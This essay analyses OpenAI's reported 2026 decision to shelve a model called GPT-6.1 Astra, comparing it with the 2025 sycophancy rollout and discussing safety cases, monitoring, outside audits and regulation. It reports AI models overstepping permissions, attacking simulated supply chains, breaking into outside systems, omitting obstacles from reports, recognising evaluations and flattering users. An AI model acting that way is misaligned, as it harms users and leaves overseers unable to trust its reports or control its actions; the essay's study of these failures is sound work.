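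The cancelled model was better in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard.

OpenAI had chosen a fairly demanding model for comparison, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only 25 days earlier. *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior (acting against what people intended). In April 2025, by contrast, Altman considered the model already in use too sycophantic.

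But GPT-6 Astra did worse in tests that simulated work with software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results on the day OpenAI shelved the model's successor. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on the simulated supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

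OpenAI and the institute both tested whether a model stays within its limits, but they ranked the same two models in opposite orders. The institute's scenarios may have been unusually tempting, or OpenAI's not tempting enough. Either way, a developer that blocks a launch based on one test of a propensity can't assume that a model that passes would also pass another organization's test.

### Persistence and permission

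Jain described the problem as a trade-off, since OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when it meets an obstacle. Persistence is therefore a propensity with an ideal band, in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' sense of the term. A model with too little persistence gives up, and one with too much does things nobody allowed.

A higher completion rate can hide the second fault. Suppose a team gives two models the same 1,000 tasks. Of these, 800 have no obstacle, 150 have one that the model may work around, and 50 require the model to ask for permission before continuing.

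| Tasks finished | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 800 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Obstacle with a permitted way around it | 90 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
| Obstacle that needs permission, finished without asking | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Total | 895 | 955 |

The new model finishes 60 more tasks, but in 15 of them it should have stopped to ask. A score for completed tasks counts those 15 as successes, much as the A/B test in April 2025 could count a flattered user as a satisfied one. The team has to record the third row separately to see the fault.

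User ratings may not reveal it either, especially if the model misreports its work, because a user who receives a finished task and a reassuring account of it has little reason to ask how the model got past the obstacle. Each of the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra therefore makes the other more dangerous.

### The decision beside that of April 2025

None of the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra connects the decision to OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over behavior problems, but the two cases can be compared.

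| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for launching | Good evaluations, and an A/B test that users liked | Better writing, longer tasks, less giving up |
| Evidence against | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Internal tests showed more overstepping and more deception than in the predecessor |
| Who decided | "We" | OpenAI, with no named decision-maker |
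| Commercial pressure | Return rates had become an important measure | A developer conference the next day, and rivals ready to take customers |
| Decision | Launch, then withdrawal within days | No launch |
| What OpenAI made public | Two post-mortems | An explanation by Jain, which the press reported without scores |

The biggest difference between the two cases was the evidence against each model. In 2025, OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the objection presented to decision-makers was based on a feeling. In 2026, it had test results and could compare them with a predecessor's. OpenAI also ran such tests at an earlier stage, putting GPT-6 Astra through what it called a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before its staff could use the model.

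Overstepping and misreporting are also easier to test than flattery. An agent leaves a record of the commands it ran and the services it contacted, which a grader can compare with the user's permissions and the agent's own report. A grader has no such record for judging whether a business plan deserved praise. The September decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will act on a behavioral fault it can measure, but weaker evidence that it will act on one that only a few experienced testers can sense.

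It remains unclear from press reports who made the decision, and whether GPT-6.1 Astra went before the Safety Advisory Group, as models do under the Preparedness Framework, or through a separate review of behavior. The reports also don't give the limit that the model missed. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but outsiders can't tell whether the bar was a number or a judgment.

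Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that losing a new model the day before a developer conference would hurt OpenAI. But OpenAI also had reasons to want to appear careful. Its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Altman had joined calls for slower development earlier in the month. Jackson adds that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety concerns. In April 2025, nobody outside OpenAI was watching for a flattering update. The decision to stop the Astra launch is to OpenAI's credit, but it doesn't show what the company would do with a popular model when under less scrutiny.

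OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. It then confirmed that the model had reached this level and released it on September 3 with stronger safeguards. The capability finding led to delay and extra protection, whereas the propensity finding a few weeks later kept a model from the public altogether. A company can monitor the use of a dangerous capability and restrict access to it, but it is harder to safeguard against a model that gives its user a false account of what it did.

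### The version that replaced it

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deceptive behavior, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects and notes that it arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

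GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better behaved than OpenAI's previous release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers this behavior in its section "Blocker Deception".

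An agent that leaves out an obstacle makes its work look better to the user than it is, which is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the cases differently. The omissions may have been rarer or less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptions, and GPT-6.2 Astra apparently did as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents at work. Checking this would require all three models' scores on the same tests. OpenAI's list of *Safety* posts from October 7 to November 9 includes a report on GPT-6.1 Terra but none on GPT-6.1 Astra.

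This also shows a limitation of comparing each model only with its predecessor. If GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than GPT-6 Astra at honest reporting, and GPT-6.2 Astra was only a little worse, then GPT-6.2 Astra looks like an improvement over GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and users never had it, so for them GPT-6.2 Astra is a small decline from GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that the company is losing ground. He may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognize a test and still behave the same way. But behavioral launch criteria depend on the model acting in the test as it would in use. Math tests are less affected by this problem, because recognizing a test doesn't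 enable a model to solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

### The release process in late 2026

The day after that launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its whole process that follows a model through three stages. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, it tries to protect against misuse by people and misaligned behavior by the model.

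The middle stage matters more for an agent than for an ordinary chatbot. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal systems. The main worries at that point are that the model will bypass security limits or send sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't. Staff can stop a research job through a system called Control Room, which cuts off further output within 35 seconds of the order.

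OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and is introducing "safety cases". *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, describes these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them.

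A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. If OpenAI had required one for the April 2025 update, those people would have had to show with evidence that it didn't flatter users more than the version in use, and explain why a good A/B result didn't settle the question. They could hardly have done so, because they had no sycophancy evaluation to cite.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment, so they weren't written for an update like that. They recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, strengthen sandboxes, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor training live. They also include one explicit gate based on a model's behavioral tendencies. Developers should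 track whether models recognize that they are being tested and set specific thresholds that block further progress.

#### The Preparedness Framework and the Model Spec

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it would also revise its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the revision to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. The company wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and combines monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

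This would be a change of principle, because the existing framework starts from what a model can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the document dates to December 2023, when OpenAI's products were mostly chatbots that answered one message at a time. OpenAI had begun to act on the new approach before rewriting the document. It trained its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and later wrote that it had strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after the Hugging Face incident. The company therefore seems to have internal limits on model behavior.

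OpenAI had apparently not finished the revision by mid-November. Its list of safety posts from October 7 to November 9 doesn't include a new framework, and the company still classified GPT-6.2 Astra by its capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI has finished revising its Model Spec, which contained the rule against sycophancy in 2025. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reports that OpenAI built the version of October 29, 2026, on five values: faithfulness, minimal harm, honesty and openness, support for human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it requires models to understand what people intend and value rather than follow their words literally.

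In cases like the April examples, this could either encourage or discourage sycophancy. A person who asks for comments on an outline may be hoping for praise, and a model could mistake that hope for their intent. The better reading, which the values of honesty and human agency support, is that they value a good outline. Much therefore depends on training, and OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. It had conceded the same about the version in force when it released the sycophantic update.

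The table sorts the main parts of the process by what they address.

| Part of the process | Actions of autonomous agents | Manner with users |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-case guidelines, September 2026 | Yes, during reinforcement learning | No |
| Planned revision of the Preparedness Framework | Yes, its main subject | Only honesty about the model's actions, capabilities and limitations |
| Tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card | Obeying restrictions, staying out of trouble in realistic workplaces | Deception of users, mental health, emotional reliance |
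| Model Spec, October 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Most of the new rules are about agents. The table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card lists alignment tests for behaviors such as respecting warnings, deceiving users about code and handling a broken search tool, but none for sycophancy. The deception tests come closest to the fault of April 2025, since a model that falsely claims to have finished a job may please its user at the expense of the truth. By Li and colleagues' test, however, a false report is sycophantic only if the user gave a cue for it.

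This emphasis is understandable, since an agent that breaks into other companies' systems can do more damage than a flattering reply. But an ordinary chatbot update with no new capabilities or tools, like the one in April 2025, could still pass through this process with much less scrutiny than an Astra model.

### The "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI's staff have also had reasons to favor a more agreeable model. In October 2025, five months after the promise, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about it. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that users weren't connecting with the new, safer version of ChatGPT. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

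The memo contained no instruction to make ChatGPT flatter users. A company can gain users with faster answers or useful new features, and OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The memo also included other goals, which the reporters don't list.

Teams that received the memo had a numerical target, a deadline and a daily measure of their progress, but the promise to block launches over behavior had no number. Stating the goal this way is dangerous because, when two versions of a model differ slightly in warmth, a rise in daily use is visible within days, while the harm from extra validation may never be detected. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back to it daily.

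Turley's complaint also suggests how OpenAI viewed the update it had released that same month, which made ChatGPT much safer for people in distress. If users found the safer version less appealing, making it warmer again would have helped a team meet the growth target. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be more of a friend.

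As part of the solution, OpenAI let customers choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", so nobody has to accept warmth they don't want. OpenAI also has more to test before a launch, because a low sycophancy score for the default personality doesn't guarantee a low score for "friendly".

There is no evidence that the target led OpenAI to release a more sycophantic model. GPT-5.2 Instant, a later model, did well when Nicholls and colleagues gave it a long conversation with a delusional user. But if OpenAI weighed safety against growth for any release that winter, it hasn't published the result.

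### Rules and demands from outside OpenAI

OpenAI's policies are now tied to some legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks termed "catastrophic" in the California law and "systemic" in the European rules. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, but also to internal use in some cases where a model might circumvent human oversight. The rules therefore address a propensity, the tendency to evade oversight, as well as capabilities. Ordinary flattery would still be hard to present as a catastrophic risk.

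OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its models. Under a White House accord on advanced AI, it committed itself to independent assessments of its safety controls, and in November 2026 it named four organizations to begin them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
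- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyze models while they train.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations to find what they leave out or could do better.

The last of these is the most relevant to sycophancy. OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 had a gap that an outsider with a copy of the Model Spec might have spotted. Transluce has experience with this kind of fault, as it has also tested whether ChatGPT reinforces delusional beliefs. The assessors will have access to model checkpoints, training data and OpenAI's researchers, but ITPro does not report that they can stop a release.

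Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reports. California sued in November, alleging that the company's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". California's attorney general based that allegation largely on incidents with agents. Demands about ChatGPT's manner have come mainly through the lawsuits over GPT-4o and the subpoena of June 2026.

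Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to the company making the decision alone. He argues that every developer gains by having the best model on the market, so a competitor in the same position might not shelve its model, and OpenAI might not next time. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The argument about incentives is strong, and the "Code Orange" memo supports it. But a regulator would face the same difficulty as OpenAI in finding a measure of behavior it trusted and a limit it could defend. For sycophancy, OpenAI has published a few scores but no limit. A more modest rule would leave the decision with the company and require it to publish the tests, limits and results for every model it releases or shelves at the last moment. Outsiders could then check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard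 that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.
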